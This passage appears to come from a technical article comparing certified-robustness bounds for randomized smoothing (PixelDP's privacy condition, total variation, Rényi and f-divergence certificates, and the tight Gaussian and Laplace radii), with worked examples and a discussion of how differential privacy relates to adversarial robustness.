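At ε = 0, the steep and shallow lines coincide, so bounding the winning class gives the same result as bounding the others. This is why PixelDP's condition, even with the exact δ, certifies a radius barely larger than total variation does. Its best choice is ε = 0 at p_A = 0.8 and 0.9, and at p_A = 0.99 both certificates give 1.318σ.

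For narrow majorities, the total variation certificate is close to the best possible, because the best ε at the edge of the certified region is s²/2, which is close to zero when the radius is small. It gives 0.251σ at p_A = 0.6, where the tight radius is 0.253σ, and 0.507σ at p_A = 0.7, where the tight radius is 0.524σ. It also certifies a larger radius than the Rényi bound up to a vote share of about 0.91. At p_A = 0.8, it gives 0.771σ and the Rényi bound gives 0.674σ.

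For confident classifiers, the certificate's radius approaches its maximum of 1.35σ, where the total variation distance reaches one half. At p_A = 0.999, the Rényi radius is nearly twice as large.

PixelDP's calibration formula can't produce this certificate, because the noise it requires becomes infinite as ε approaches zero. Balle and Wang point out this defect and show that Gaussian noise is (0, δ)-differentially private with δ = s/2. This δ is slightly larger than the total variation distance, but it gives a certified radius that can be computed by hand, σ · (2p_A − 1). For p_A = 0.8 the radius is 0.6σ, more than twice what PixelDP certifies, and for p_A = 0.99 it is 0.98σ.

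*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) uses nearly the same quantity to measure the privacy loss of networks trained on private data. Its measure is the greatest distance between the trade-off function and the line of pure guessing, which for a symmetric curve is the total variation distance divided by √2. A single number suits the paper's purpose, which is to show that the loss can't be small unless the noise is large. But a certificate has to describe the curve at one particular vote share, which is often far from where the distance is greatest.

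Total variation also bounds the accuracy of a classifier that adds noise once and returns the resulting label, without a vote. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that an attack can reduce such a classifier's expected accuracy by at most the total variation distance. For s = 0.5, a classifier with 82 percent accuracy keeps at least 62 percent under attack. On CIFAR-10, they report over 82 percent accuracy without an attack and a guaranteed 45 percent against attacks of length 0.5.

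The trade-off function improves this bound too. Because the function is convex, its average over many images is at least its value at their average error rate, so we can insert the overall accuracy into the Gaussian formula. For 82 percent accuracy and s = 0.5, this guarantees 66 percent instead of 62 percent.

### Laplace noise

Laplace noise lets us see the effect of PixelDP's condition separately from that of the calibration formula. Its density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|z|/λ), where the scale λ corresponds to σ. From here on, r denotes the attack size measured as the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Shifting the noise by r changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/λ), so the noisy image is differentially private with ε = r/λ and δ = 0, without any approximation.

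With δ = 0, the condition in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* becomes p_A > e^(2r/λ) · p_B. The certified radius is

(λ/2) · ln(p_A/p_B).

If we instead bound the votes outside A, the winner keeps at least 1 − e^(r/λ) · (1 − p_A), and the runner-up gets at most e^(r/λ) · p_B. The winner stays ahead as long as r is below

−λ · ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of 2.30λ, while the bound on the other classes certifies 3.91λ. The ratio between the two radii approaches 2 as the vote approaches unanimity. For a narrow majority the radii are close, at 0.20λ and 0.22λ for p_A = 0.6.

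Li and colleagues derived the larger radius differently, by letting the order of the Rényi divergence go to infinity. The divergence between the two Laplace distributions then approaches r/λ, and the divergence needed to change the predicted class approaches −ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

With two classes, the larger Laplace radius is the best possible. Suppose the attacker increases a single pixel by r, and the base classifier returns "teddy bear" when that pixel in the noisy copy is more than r above its clean value, and "panda" otherwise. On the clean image, the noise raises the pixel by more than r with probability ½ · e^(−r/λ). On the attacked image, the noise is centred on the boundary, so the vote is tied. Therefore, no certificate can include an attack of size r if p_A = 1 − ½ · e^(−r/λ). Solving for r gives −λ · ln(2(1 − p_A)), which is the certified radius for p_B = 1 − p_A.

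Li and colleagues report that other researchers had already proved the bound tight in the binary case. They probably mean Teng and colleagues, who worked on certificates for this kind of attack. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the exact minimum of Q(A) for Laplace noise, including the cases where the winner may lose. As long as the minimum is at least one half, it equals 1 − e^(r/λ) · (1 − p_A). Below one half, a different formula takes over:

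e^(−r/λ) / (4(1 − p_A)).

The Laplace trade-off function is therefore a straight line until it falls to a height of one half, where it begins to bend. A certificate needs only the straight part, so the single pair ε = r/λ and δ = 0 is enough for every vote share. The Gaussian curve bends everywhere, so PixelDP would have needed a different pair for each vote share.

With more than two classes, PixelDP's condition can certify a larger radius than Li and colleagues' bound. For the image with 40 percent of the votes for "panda" and 10 percent for each of six other classes, PixelDP's condition certifies 0.69λ and theirs certifies 0.36λ. As with Gaussian noise, the direct inequality may give a larger radius when the top class lacks a majority.

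In experiments with Laplace noise, PixelDP's certificate and the later one by Teng and colleagues differ less than one might expect from the formulas. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares the two on CIFAR-10, using networks trained on noisy images. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 55.7 percent with PixelDP's certificate and 60.4 percent with the later one. At radius 1.0 the figures are 33.2 and 38.8 percent, but at radius 2.0 PixelDP is ahead, with 17.0 percent against 16.3 percent. This can't happen if both methods treat the task as binary and use the same votes and noise, because the later radius is then always at least as large. The two sets of results therefore probably differ in more than the inequality used to compute the radius.

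## Why does the Rényi radius stay below the best one?

The Rényi certificate reaches about four fifths of the radius that the vote shares allow. The entire loss comes from the data-processing inequality, which bounds the divergence between the classifier's two label distributions by the divergence between the two distributions of noisy images. With Gaussian noise, the label divergence is always smaller than this bound. The rest of the proof is exact, including the divergence between the noisy images and the minimum divergence that Li and colleagues calculate for changing the winner.

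### What a label leaves out

For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 1, the Rényi radius is 1.908 at the best order, α = 1.4. An attack of that length creates a divergence of 1.4 · 1.908²/2 = 2.55 between the clouds of noisy copies around the original and attacked images. Lowering the probability of "panda" to a tie with the runner-up also takes a divergence of 2.55, so the certificate extends no further. This radius would be the best possible if some classifier's labels preserved the whole divergence.

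No classifier does. In the half-space that Cohen and colleagues identified as the worst case, "panda" keeps a share of Φ(2.326 − 1.908) = 0.662. The votes change from 99 and 1 percent to 66.2 and 33.8 percent, and the divergence between these two lists is

(1/0.4) · log(0.662^1.4 · 0.99^(−0.4) + 0.338^1.4 · 0.01^(−0.4)) = 1.66.

About a third of the divergence has disappeared. It disappears because a label records which region a noisy image fell into, but not where in the region. The likelihood ratio Q/P is 13.7 at the boundary of the "teddy bear" region and 92 one standard deviation further out, and the label replaces all these values with their average, 33.8. In the "panda" region the ratio runs from nearly zero up to 13.7, and the label replaces it with 0.67. This averaging lowers the moment inside the Rényi divergence:

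| | Noisy images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the "panda" region | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| Contribution of the "teddy bear" region | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| Moment of order 1.4 | 2.77 | 1.95 |
| Divergence | 2.55 | 1.66 |

Averaging would lose no information if the ratio were constant within each region. With Gaussian noise, the ratio changes all along the direction of v, so averaging loses information for every classifier. With Laplace noise, by contrast, the ratio equals e^(r/λ) everywhere in the region that the worst classifier labels "teddy bear", so averaging doesn't change it there. This explains why Li and colleagues' Laplace certificate, which depends only on the largest ratio, is tight with two classes.

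Two coins also illustrate the Gaussian loss. Suppose one lands heads 99 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Their divergence of order 1.4 is 2.55, the same as for the clouds at s = 1.908, and at every other order the coins' divergence is smaller than the clouds'. A proof that uses only upper bounds on Rényi divergences must therefore also hold for the coins, where the vote is tied, so it cannot rule out a tie for the clouds at this s.

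### Divergences that a yes-or-no test can capture

Privacy researchers found the same loss while studying a different question. Differential privacy can be interpreted in terms of the guessing problem, and Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, asked whether privacy definitions based on other divergences can be too. They define the k-cut of a divergence between two distributions as the largest value that remains when each observation is reduced to one of k labels. A divergence is k-generated if it always equals its k-cut.

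The hockey-stick divergence behind (ε, δ)-privacy is 2-generated because it compares the probabilities two distributions give a single set, and a point is either in the set or not. Rényi divergence isn't k-generated for any finite k. Balle and colleagues prove this for every divergence built from a strictly convex function, and Rényi divergence is built from t^α, which is strictly convex.

Their example has three outcomes, which are equally likely under one distribution and have probabilities in the ratio p² : p : 1 under the other. For α = 2 and p = 1/16, the full divergence is 3.48 and the best yes-or-no question preserves 3.43. Although they describe this difference as small but strictly positive, it is large for the Gaussian clouds. The half-space with p_A = 0.99 preserved 1.66 out of 2.55, and moving its boundary to the best place raises this only to 1.70.

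A vote between two classes is a yes-or-no test, so we can replace the full divergence in the Rényi certificate with its 2-cut. This raises the radius at order 1.4 from 1.908 to about 2.31, and at an order of about 1.27 the radius reaches the tight value of 2.326. The data-processing step therefore accounts for the entire loss. This isn't a practical improvement, though, because calculating the 2-cut means searching the half-spaces of the Neyman–Pearson argument, which already give the tight radius directly.

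Balle and colleagues also construct a 2-generated divergence for Gaussian noise. In the notation used here, it is the largest difference Φ⁻¹(P(S)) − Φ⁻¹(Q(S)) over all sets S, and it equals s for the two clouds. Applying the data-processing inequality to this divergence gives the tight bound, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(Q(A)) ≤ s. The loss therefore comes from the choice of divergence, not from the inequality.

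### How large the loss is

With two classes, the ratio of the Rényi radius to the tight radius has a simple limit at each end of p_A's range. Both limits follow from the formulas for the radii, though neither seems to have been published.

Start with a narrow majority, p_A = ½ + h for a small h. A tie then takes a divergence of about 2αh². The clouds create αs²/2, so α cancels and the certified radius is 2hσ at every order. The tight radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(½ + h), or about √(2π) · hσ. The ratio is

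2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

This number comes from how much one bit reveals about a very small shift, which Fisher information measures. For such shifts, the Rényi divergence of every order is proportional to the Fisher information. A point's exact position along v, in units of noise, has a Fisher information of 1. The bit that records only which side of x the point lies on has φ(0)²/(½ · ½) = 2/π, or 0.64, where φ(0) = 1/√(2π) is the normal density at its centre. The bit therefore has 64 percent as much divergence as the exact position. Since divergence grows with the square of the attack size, the Rényi radius is √0.64, or 0.8, times the best one.

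For a confident classifier, write u = 1 − p_A. The divergence needed for a tie is the logarithm of a sum of two terms, divided by α − 1, and the "panda" term becomes negligible as u approaches zero. Dropping it makes the required divergence slightly smaller, so the certificate remains valid. (Balle and colleagues drop the same term when they convert Rényi guarantees into (ε, δ)-privacy.) What remains is the condition

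s² < (2/α) · ln(1/u) − (2/(α − 1)) · ln 2.

Choosing the best α gives a radius in closed form:

r < σ · (√(2 ln(1/u)) − √(2 ln 2)).

For p_A = 0.99 this is 1.857σ, not far below the 1.908σ of the full formula. The tight radius approaches σ · √(2 ln(1/u)) as u goes to zero, so the gap between the two certificates widens toward σ · √(2 ln 2), or 1.18σ. Their ratio still tends to 1, because both radii grow without limit.

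| p_A | Rényi | Tight | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.202 | 0.253 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.908 | 2.326 | 82% | 0.42 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 4.094 | 4.753 | 86% | 0.66 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹² | 6.261 | 7.034 | 89% | 0.77 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 20.28 | 21.27 | 95% | 0.99 |

The convergence is too slow to matter in practice. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the Rényi radius is only 85 percent of the tight radius. A Rényi certificate for Gaussian noise therefore gives between 80 and 85 percent of the tight radius in nearly every realistic two-class case.

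### Why no choice of α closes the gap

The Rényi bound is below the tight bound at every order α, so optimising over α narrows the gap but cannot close it. For a panda image with p_A = 0.9 and an attack of size s = 1, the tight bound guarantees "panda" a share of 0.611. The Rényi bound guarantees 0.505 as α approaches 1, 0.516 at α = 1.5, 0.507 at α = 2 and 0.415 at α = 3. The best of these is almost 0.1 too low, whereas the best (ε, δ) pair gives the tight value.

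The difference becomes clear if we break the Rényi divergence into hockey-stick divergences, the quantities that make up the privacy profile. Write β for e^ε, and put the attacked cloud first:

H_β = the largest value of Q(S) − β · P(S) over all sets S.

For β below 1 one subtracts 1 − β, so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A smooth convex function is a sum of many small kinks, and each kink contributes one hockey-stick divergence. For t^α the sum is

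E_P[(Q/P)^α] = 1 + α(α − 1) · ∫₀^∞ β^(α−2) · H_β dβ.

The moment thus mixes the hockey-stick divergences H_β of all orders β. The labels of a half-space classifier preserve H_β in full only when β equals the likelihood ratio on the classifier's boundary, and they lose part of it at other orders. Changing α shifts weight between small and large β, but every β keeps a positive weight β^(α−2), so the moment always includes those losses. An (ε, δ) pair uses only one β, and one can choose the β at which nothing is lost.

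With two classes, combining several Rényi orders doesn't help either. Each order gives a lower bound on the single number Q(A), and optimising α already gives the highest of these bounds.

The Rényi divergences of all orders together describe the clouds completely. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, note that the moments are the moment generating function of the log-likelihood ratio. For Gaussian clouds this function determines the ratio's distribution, and with it the whole trade-off curve. Working backwards from the exact divergences to that curve would give the tight radius. The certificate instead applies the data-processing inequality to one order at a time and uses each divergence only as an upper limit, and the pair of coins satisfies all these limits.

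### Certification as a convex problem

Rényi divergence is closely related to the f-divergences, a large family that includes most of the measures in this comparison. Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(Q/P)].

The function ½|t − 1| gives total variation, t · log t gives Kullback–Leibler divergence, and (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. (The letter f also stands for the base classifier, but in D_f it always means this function.) All f-divergences obey the data-processing inequality, so Li and colleagues' method works with any of them. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, worked out the certificates for several. With two classes and σ = 1, the radii are:

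| Divergence | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.251 | 1.318 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.202 | 1.431 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.202 | 1.797 |
| χ² | 0.202 | 1.797 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.202 | 1.908 |
| Tight radius | 0.253 | 2.326 |

In Hayes's comparison, Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a smaller radius than χ² and, for nearly all vote shares, a smaller one than the Hellinger distance. But his formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians omits a factor of ½, which makes the radius too small by a factor of √2. With the factor restored, Kullback–Leibler and χ² give the same radius in the binary case, and both give a larger one than Hellinger.

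For narrow majorities, all the smooth divergences give nearly the same radius, about 80 percent of the tight one, because for small shifts they are all proportional to Fisher information. Total variation does much better there because its function, ½|t − 1|, has a kink at a likelihood ratio of 1, close to the ratio on the worst classifier's boundary. The function is linear on each side of the kink, so replacing the ratios on one side with their average doesn't change the function's average value. For confident predictions, the boundary is at a much higher ratio, too far from the kink for total variation to have the same advantage.

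Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, turned this approach into a general method for any kind of noise. Rose and Oprea, who build on it, restate its main theorems. One starts with an upper bound τ on the divergence between the clean and the attacked cloud, for one or more choices of f. If p_A and p_B are all we know about the classifier, the clean votes form the list θ = (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B). Certification then means finding the attacked list ζ in which the winner does worst:

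minimise ζ_A − ζ_B, subject to D_f(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ for each chosen f,

where the three entries of ζ are non-negative and add up to 1. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably, and the prediction is safe if the minimum is positive. With a Rényi constraint, this is the search that Li and colleagues solved by hand. *CRFL* (2021) uses the same framework with Kullback–Leibler divergence for noise added to a model's parameters instead of its input.

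The theorem also holds in reverse. If the minimum is negative, the winner loses for some pair of distributions within the divergence limits and some classifier with the given vote shares. The convex problem therefore gives the best certificate that can be derived from those limits. The certificate is loose only when the limits allow distributions that no attack can produce, such as the pair of coins.

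Hockey-stick limits exclude the harmful ones. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that two of them, one with a suitable order β for the winner and one with a suitable order for the runner-up, give the best certificate possible from p_A and p_B. The function behind H_β is zero up to β and then rises in a straight line, so averaging loses nothing when the kink is on the region's boundary. For the image with 70, 20 and 10 percent of the votes, the best orders are 1.13 for the winner and 1.41 for the runner-up, which correspond to the two values of ε found earlier. Rose and Oprea's restatement requires the winner's order to be at least as large as the runner-up's, but this must be reversed, since the boundary of the winner's region has the lower likelihood ratio. With two classes, the boundaries are the same, so one order is enough.

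### Knowing more than the vote shares

The tight radius is the limit only for someone who knows nothing about the classifier beyond p_A and p_B. Dvijotham and colleagues have a second theorem, for the case where we know the full distribution of the scores on noisy copies of the clean image. Let ψ be the score for "panda" on one noisy copy and t the likelihood ratio at that copy. Under attack, the average of ψ is the clean average of t · ψ. For any number κ and any λ > 0, define

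f*(u) = the largest value of u · t − λ · f(t) over all t ≥ 0.

By this definition, (κ − ψ) · t is at most λ · f(t) + f*(κ − ψ) at every point. Averaging both sides over the clean cloud gives

E_Q[ψ] ≥ κ − λτ − E_P[f*(κ − ψ)].

The right-hand side depends only on the clean cloud, so we can estimate it from the same runs as the vote shares. Every κ and λ gives a valid bound, and by the theorem, the best choice makes the bound exact for the given divergence limit.

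With the χ² divergence, the bound can be calculated by hand. The attacked average is at least the clean average minus √τ times the standard deviation of the scores, where τ = e^(s²) − 1 for Gaussian noise. Suppose there are two classes and "panda" has an average score of 0.9. If the scores are votes, their standard deviation is 0.3 and the certified radius is 1.01σ. If they are graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average stays above one half up to 1.68σ.

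That exceeds 1.28σ, the tight radius for an average of 0.9. The larger radius is possible because the worst classifier for that average scores every noisy copy 0 or 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 rules out that classifier. This example uses the crude χ² bound, so knowing how the scores vary can increase the radius more than choosing the best divergence.

Such information also helps with real networks. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* reports improvements in either certified robustness or computing time on several image tasks and an audio task. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* found that using the distribution of the scores gives better guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than using only their average. However, this information has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate also needs a confidence limit for the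 variance or the whole distribution of the scores. With few samples, this can cancel part of the gain.

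## What does the privacy analogy capture, and what does it miss?

PixelDP treats an image as if it were a database. Each part of the privacy problem then has a counterpart in the robustness problem:

| Differential privacy | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|
| A database | An image |
| A row, such as one patient's record | A pixel |
| Two neighbouring databases | Two images at most r apart |
| A noisy statistic | A noisy copy of the image |
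| An observer's test of which database produced the statistic | The base classifier's decision about the noisy copy |

The last row shows why the robustness guarantee doesn't depend on which network processes the noisy image. A hospital that publishes a noisy count can't know who will analyse it or with what software, so its privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible analysis. A neural network that labels noisy images is one such analysis.

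The analogy also shows how to handle noise inside a network. Earlier defences randomized networks without a rule for how much noise to add. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* attributes the failure of two of them to too little noise, for instance because the designers hadn't matched it to the sensitivity of the preceding layers. Another defence added noise in every layer, although one layer is enough for a guarantee.

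Differential privacy's rule of scaling noise to sensitivity also works with the tight bound. If the layers before the noise have sensitivity Δ, the certified radius in the binary case is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)/Δ. For a prediction with p_A = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ when Δ = 1 and 1.16σ when Δ = 2.

### Distance instead of neighbours

Ordinary differential privacy distinguishes only between databases that are neighbours and databases that aren't. For attacks of varying size, a better model is the version Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed in 2013, in which the guarantee depends on distance. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the problem they wanted to solve. If each person adds noise to a single record before sending it to a collector, ordinary differential privacy with a small ε makes every record nearly indistinguishable from every other, however different they are,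 and the collected data become useless.

In the distance-based version, called metric differential privacy, a computation M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for all inputs x and x′ and all sets S. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) recommends choosing the distance d to suit the application. Take a phone that reports a noisy location, with ε = 0.7 per kilometre. For two places one kilometre apart, the probabilities of any report differ by a factor of at most 2. For places ten kilometres apart the factor can reach 1,100. A weather service can therefore learn which city the user is in, but not which street.

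According to *Directional Privacy for Deep Learning* (2022), the metric version also obeys the data-processing inequality, so a certificate can use it in the same way. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on this version from 2013 to 2024, with applications to location services, text and images.

Laplace noise on an image fits the definition exactly, with ε = 1/λ and d the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Gaussian noise needs an additional δ, which *Local Distribution Obfuscation via Probability Coupling* (2019) includes in its version of the definition. Even with this addition, no fixed ε and δ < 1 work at all distances, because the δ that Gaussian noise requires tends to 1 as the inputs move apart. The Gaussian trade-off curve describes this noise better, since its parameter s = r/σ is proportional to the distance r.

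This is why the guarantee weakens gradually. If "panda" has 99 percent of the clean votes, it keeps at least 97 percent under an attack of length 0.5σ, 91 percent at σ and 63 percent at 2σ. (The PixelDP paper describes the same effect, but its text has ε halve when the attack doubles in length. Its formula correctly doubles ε.)

The choice of distance matters in both privacy and robustness. *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (2018) warns that a poor choice can harm privacy. Someone at a hospital with a large campus gains little privacy from adding 200 metres of noise to their location, because every nearby point is also part of the hospital. For images, changing all 150,000 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by a single brightness step is a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.52. A certificate with radius 1 doesn't cover this change, even though people would hardly notice it.

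### Every input, or one

A privacy guarantee must hold for all neighbouring pairs of datasets at once, and Sarwate and colleagues describe it as a property of the algorithm, independent of the data. A robustness certificate, by contrast, applies to a single image and depends on the p_A measured for that image.

No useful classifier could have a certificate for every image. Suppose every possible image had a certified radius of at least 0.5. One could then turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a teapot in steps of length 0.4, and no step could change the label, so the classifier would call the teapot a panda. Some images, those near the decision boundaries, must therefore have no certificate.

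The smoothed classifier g isn't differentially private, although the noisy images it uses are. It always gives different labels to two almost identical images on either side of a decision boundary, which differential privacy doesn't allow for any δ below 1. Lecuyer and colleagues likewise note that their averaged scores don't satisfy differential privacy and don't need to.

Privacy must also hold for all sets of outputs, including rare ones. Suppose an attack of length 1.4σ raises the share of "teapot" from 1 vote in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Anyone who sees a single noisy label of "teapot" then has strong evidence about which image went in. With ε = 1, the privacy inequality would need a δ of nearly 0.01 to allow this increase. The certificate only requires "panda" to keep its majority, which it does here because it has 99 percent of the clean votes.

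### How large ε and δ may be

With Laplace noise and two classes, a prediction with p_A = 0.99 survives attacks of length up to 3.91λ. At that length ε is 3.91 and e^ε is 50, so an attack can multiply the other class's 1 percent of votes by up to 50, which produces a tie. The same factor would be alarming for a hospital, because an observer who at first thinks two databases equally likely could end up 98 percent sure of one of them. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0, the observer could be at most 57 percent sure.

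With Gaussian noise, the same prediction survives an attack of almost 2.33σ. At that size, someone who knew both the clean and the attacked image could correctly identify which one had been submitted from a single noisy copy 88 percent of the time. The noise therefore prevents the attack from changing the prediction even though it hides the attack poorly.

A certificate can also tolerate a much larger δ than a privacy guarantee can. In privacy, δ can stand for an outright disclosure, such as the publication of one patient's full record. Suppose a faulty noise generator adds no noise in one run out of twenty. This would be unacceptable for publishing private pictures, because one release in twenty would show the original. In a smoothed classifier, the fault gives an attacker control of at most the 5 percent of votes that come from the faulty runs, which does little harm. For p_A = 0.99, the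 tight radius falls only from 2.33σ to 2.24σ.

### Repeated runs

If the hospital published its noisy count 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the figures and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 10 to 1. The hospital therefore has to limit how many times it publishes the count.

Running a smoothed classifier repeatedly on noisy copies of an image does not weaken its certificate, but anyone who collected the copies could average them to recover the image. Averaging 100,000 copies with σ = 0.5, the sample used for a reliable certificate, leaves an error of about 0.4 brightness steps per pixel value, so the reconstruction would be almost perfect.

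### What the adversary does

A privacy adversary tries to infer the input from the output, while a robustness adversary already knows both the original and perturbed images and chooses the perturbation to try to change the output.

Differential privacy requires the noise to stay secret for longer than randomized smoothing does. A hospital that publishes a noisy figure must never reveal the noise, since an observer could subtract it. The owner of a smoothed classifier can publish all the noise after giving an answer, as long as no one could predict it beforehand. An attacker who knew the coming draws could search for an image on which those draws produce a wrong estimate.

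Privacy and certification also differ in who the observer is. A privacy designer treats every observer as a threat and wants them all to guess badly. In certification, the observer is the defender's own base classifier, so the defender can measure how often it errs on the clean image. That measurement makes it possible to certify a prediction when ε is large.

### What PixelDP leaves unprotected

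PixelDP doesn't keep its training data private. If a hospital trains a network on patients' scans, differentially private training limits how much the finished network can depend on any one patient's scan, whereas PixelDP limits how much small changes to a new scan can affect its diagnosis. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. PixelDP adds noise during training, but this doesn't prevent the network from memorizing a scan.

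PixelDP also doesn't protect the image a user submits, because the operator receives the clean image and adds the noise afterwards. Even if the user added the noise and sent only one copy, that copy would have to show what the picture contains for the network to classify it. If two photographs typically differ by 0.3 in each of their 150,000 values, the Euclidean distance between them is about 116. That is about 230 times the noise level of σ = 0.5, so the noise can hide only small differences between nearly identical pictures.

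*Inference Privacy* (2024) treats protecting users' inputs at prediction time as a problem of its own. Like PixelDP, it gives a guarantee for pairs of inputs within a chosen radius, but its purpose is to stop others from learning the input.

### A shared definition

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, turned the likeness into a formal statement. They start from a form of privacy based on Rényi divergence, which Mironov introduced in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017). A randomized computation M is private in this sense if

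D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ε for all inputs x and x′ at most r apart.

They then call a randomized classifier robust if the same inequality holds around most images. More precisely, the probability that a randomly drawn image has some x′ within distance r of it that violates the inequality must be at most γ. When γ = 0, the two definitions agree, except on inputs that never occur in the data.

The proof follows directly from the definitions. The small exception matters more for privacy than for robustness, because few people need a certificate for an image that will never occur, but privacy is also supposed to protect patients with highly unusual records.

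The equivalence is true, but it concerns a classifier M that adds noise once and returns a single label, while a certificate concerns the winner of a vote. A classifier that ignores the image and picks labels at random is perfectly robust by this definition, with ε = 0, but its votes are tied, so no image gets a certificate. Conversely, a linear classifier without noise gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than the image's distance from the boundary. Yet if some of the data lie close to the boundary, it isn't robust for any finite ε under the definition with γ = 0, because two nearby images on opposite sides get different labels with certainty.

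Turning the definition into a certificate also requires the vote shares, which Pinot and colleagues use in their 2021 paper on randomized classifiers. They prove that the winner can't change if its share exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2ε, where ε bounds the total variation distance. With Gaussian noise and two classes, this gives exactly the total variation certificate, which is 1.318σ for p_A = 0.99.

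Their corresponding result for Rényi divergence gives at most 1.25σ, although Li and colleagues had already certified 1.908σ with the same divergence. As in PixelDP, the loss occurs because the proof applies the inequality directly to the winner's large share. Applying the inequality only to the other class would give 1.86σ.

The choice of divergence remains a weak point in this account. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, prefers Rényi divergence because it is "stronger" than the other common measures, meaning that a bound on it implies bounds on them. But for narrow majorities, total variation certifies a larger radius than Rényi divergence does. In 2021 the group described the question of which measure is most suitable as open, though the trade-off curve answers it for Gaussian noise and known vote shares.

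The 2021 paper does add results about whole populations of images, which certificates for single images don't provide. One limits how much worse a robust classifier can do on new images than on its n training images. Up to constant factors, the limit is

√(N · K/n) + ε,

where K is the number of classes and N is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the training images. Unfortunately, if no two training images are close enough to share a ball, N equals n and the first term is √K. That exceeds 1, so the limit excludes nothing. The authors acknowledge that their bound is too large to be informative in high dimensions.

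The 2019 note also claims that when an application needs both privacy and robustness, as in image or voice recognition, the same tools can provide both at once. They can, but privacy requires much more noise. To protect against attacks of length 1 when p_A = 0.99, the tight certificate needs σ = 0.43. For one noisy copy to be private at the same distance, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ must be 3.73, almost nine times as large. If the system releases 300 copies, σ must be about 65. On ImageNet, accuracy had already dropped to 44 percent at σ = 1.

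Another suggestion is to test privacy with methods for attacking classifiers. This seems more promising because it needs no common noise level. A single pair of neighbouring databases is enough to refute a privacy claim if their output distributions differ by more than the stated ε and δ allow.

### The dispute over the name

Lecuyer and colleagues concluded from their experience that differential privacy is a "uniquely generic, broadly applicable, and flexible foundation" for certified defences, which they attributed to its post-processing property. They expected the method to work for other data, such as word counts, wherever one can measure a change in the input and bound the sensitivity to it.

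Cohen and colleagues dropped the name a year later, explaining in a footnote that their proof doesn't use differential privacy. Their theorem covers just as wide a range of networks, since it allows any base classifier, deterministic or random.

The word "uniquely" is therefore too strong. A certificate doesn't depend on the network's structure if its bound holds for every possible decision region. Differential privacy provides such a bound, but so do the Neyman–Pearson lemma and any measure that obeys the data-processing inequality. The claim was more reasonable in 2018, when the main alternative was to analyse the network layer by layer.

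The footnote is accurate about the proof, but privacy theory was already strong enough to give the tight radius, which follows from the exact privacy profile of Gaussian noise that Balle and Wang had published nine months earlier. Privacy researchers had no reason to look for that radius. A hospital, for example, needs one guarantee that covers every output and has no use for a bound that is best at a single measured vote share.

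"Randomized smoothing" is still the better name because it describes what the method does, while "PixelDP" suggests that the method keeps pixels private. The privacy derivation still appears under the newer name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, has a section called "Randomized Smoothing via Privacy".

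## When is privacy accounting still useful for certificates?

A hospital may release a noisy count of patients with diabetes, use that count to decide which age group to study next, and then release a second noisy count. Privacy researchers call the combination of such steps composition. Privacy accounting means calculating how much the steps reveal together.

Privacy accounting is useful when a single vote depends on several noisy steps. For example, a classifier might use a noisy copy of an image to find the relevant part, then process that part again with less noise. The thousands of runs that estimate p_A need no accounting, because each run is a separate vote.

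### The Gaussian rule

Suppose the first step outputs m₁, the image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁. The second step computes a function of the clean image, adds noise with standard deviation σ₂ and outputs the result, m₂. The function may depend on m₁, but for every fixed m₁ its sensitivity is at most 1, so an attack of length r changes its value by at most r. The base classifier then predicts a label from m₁ and m₂.

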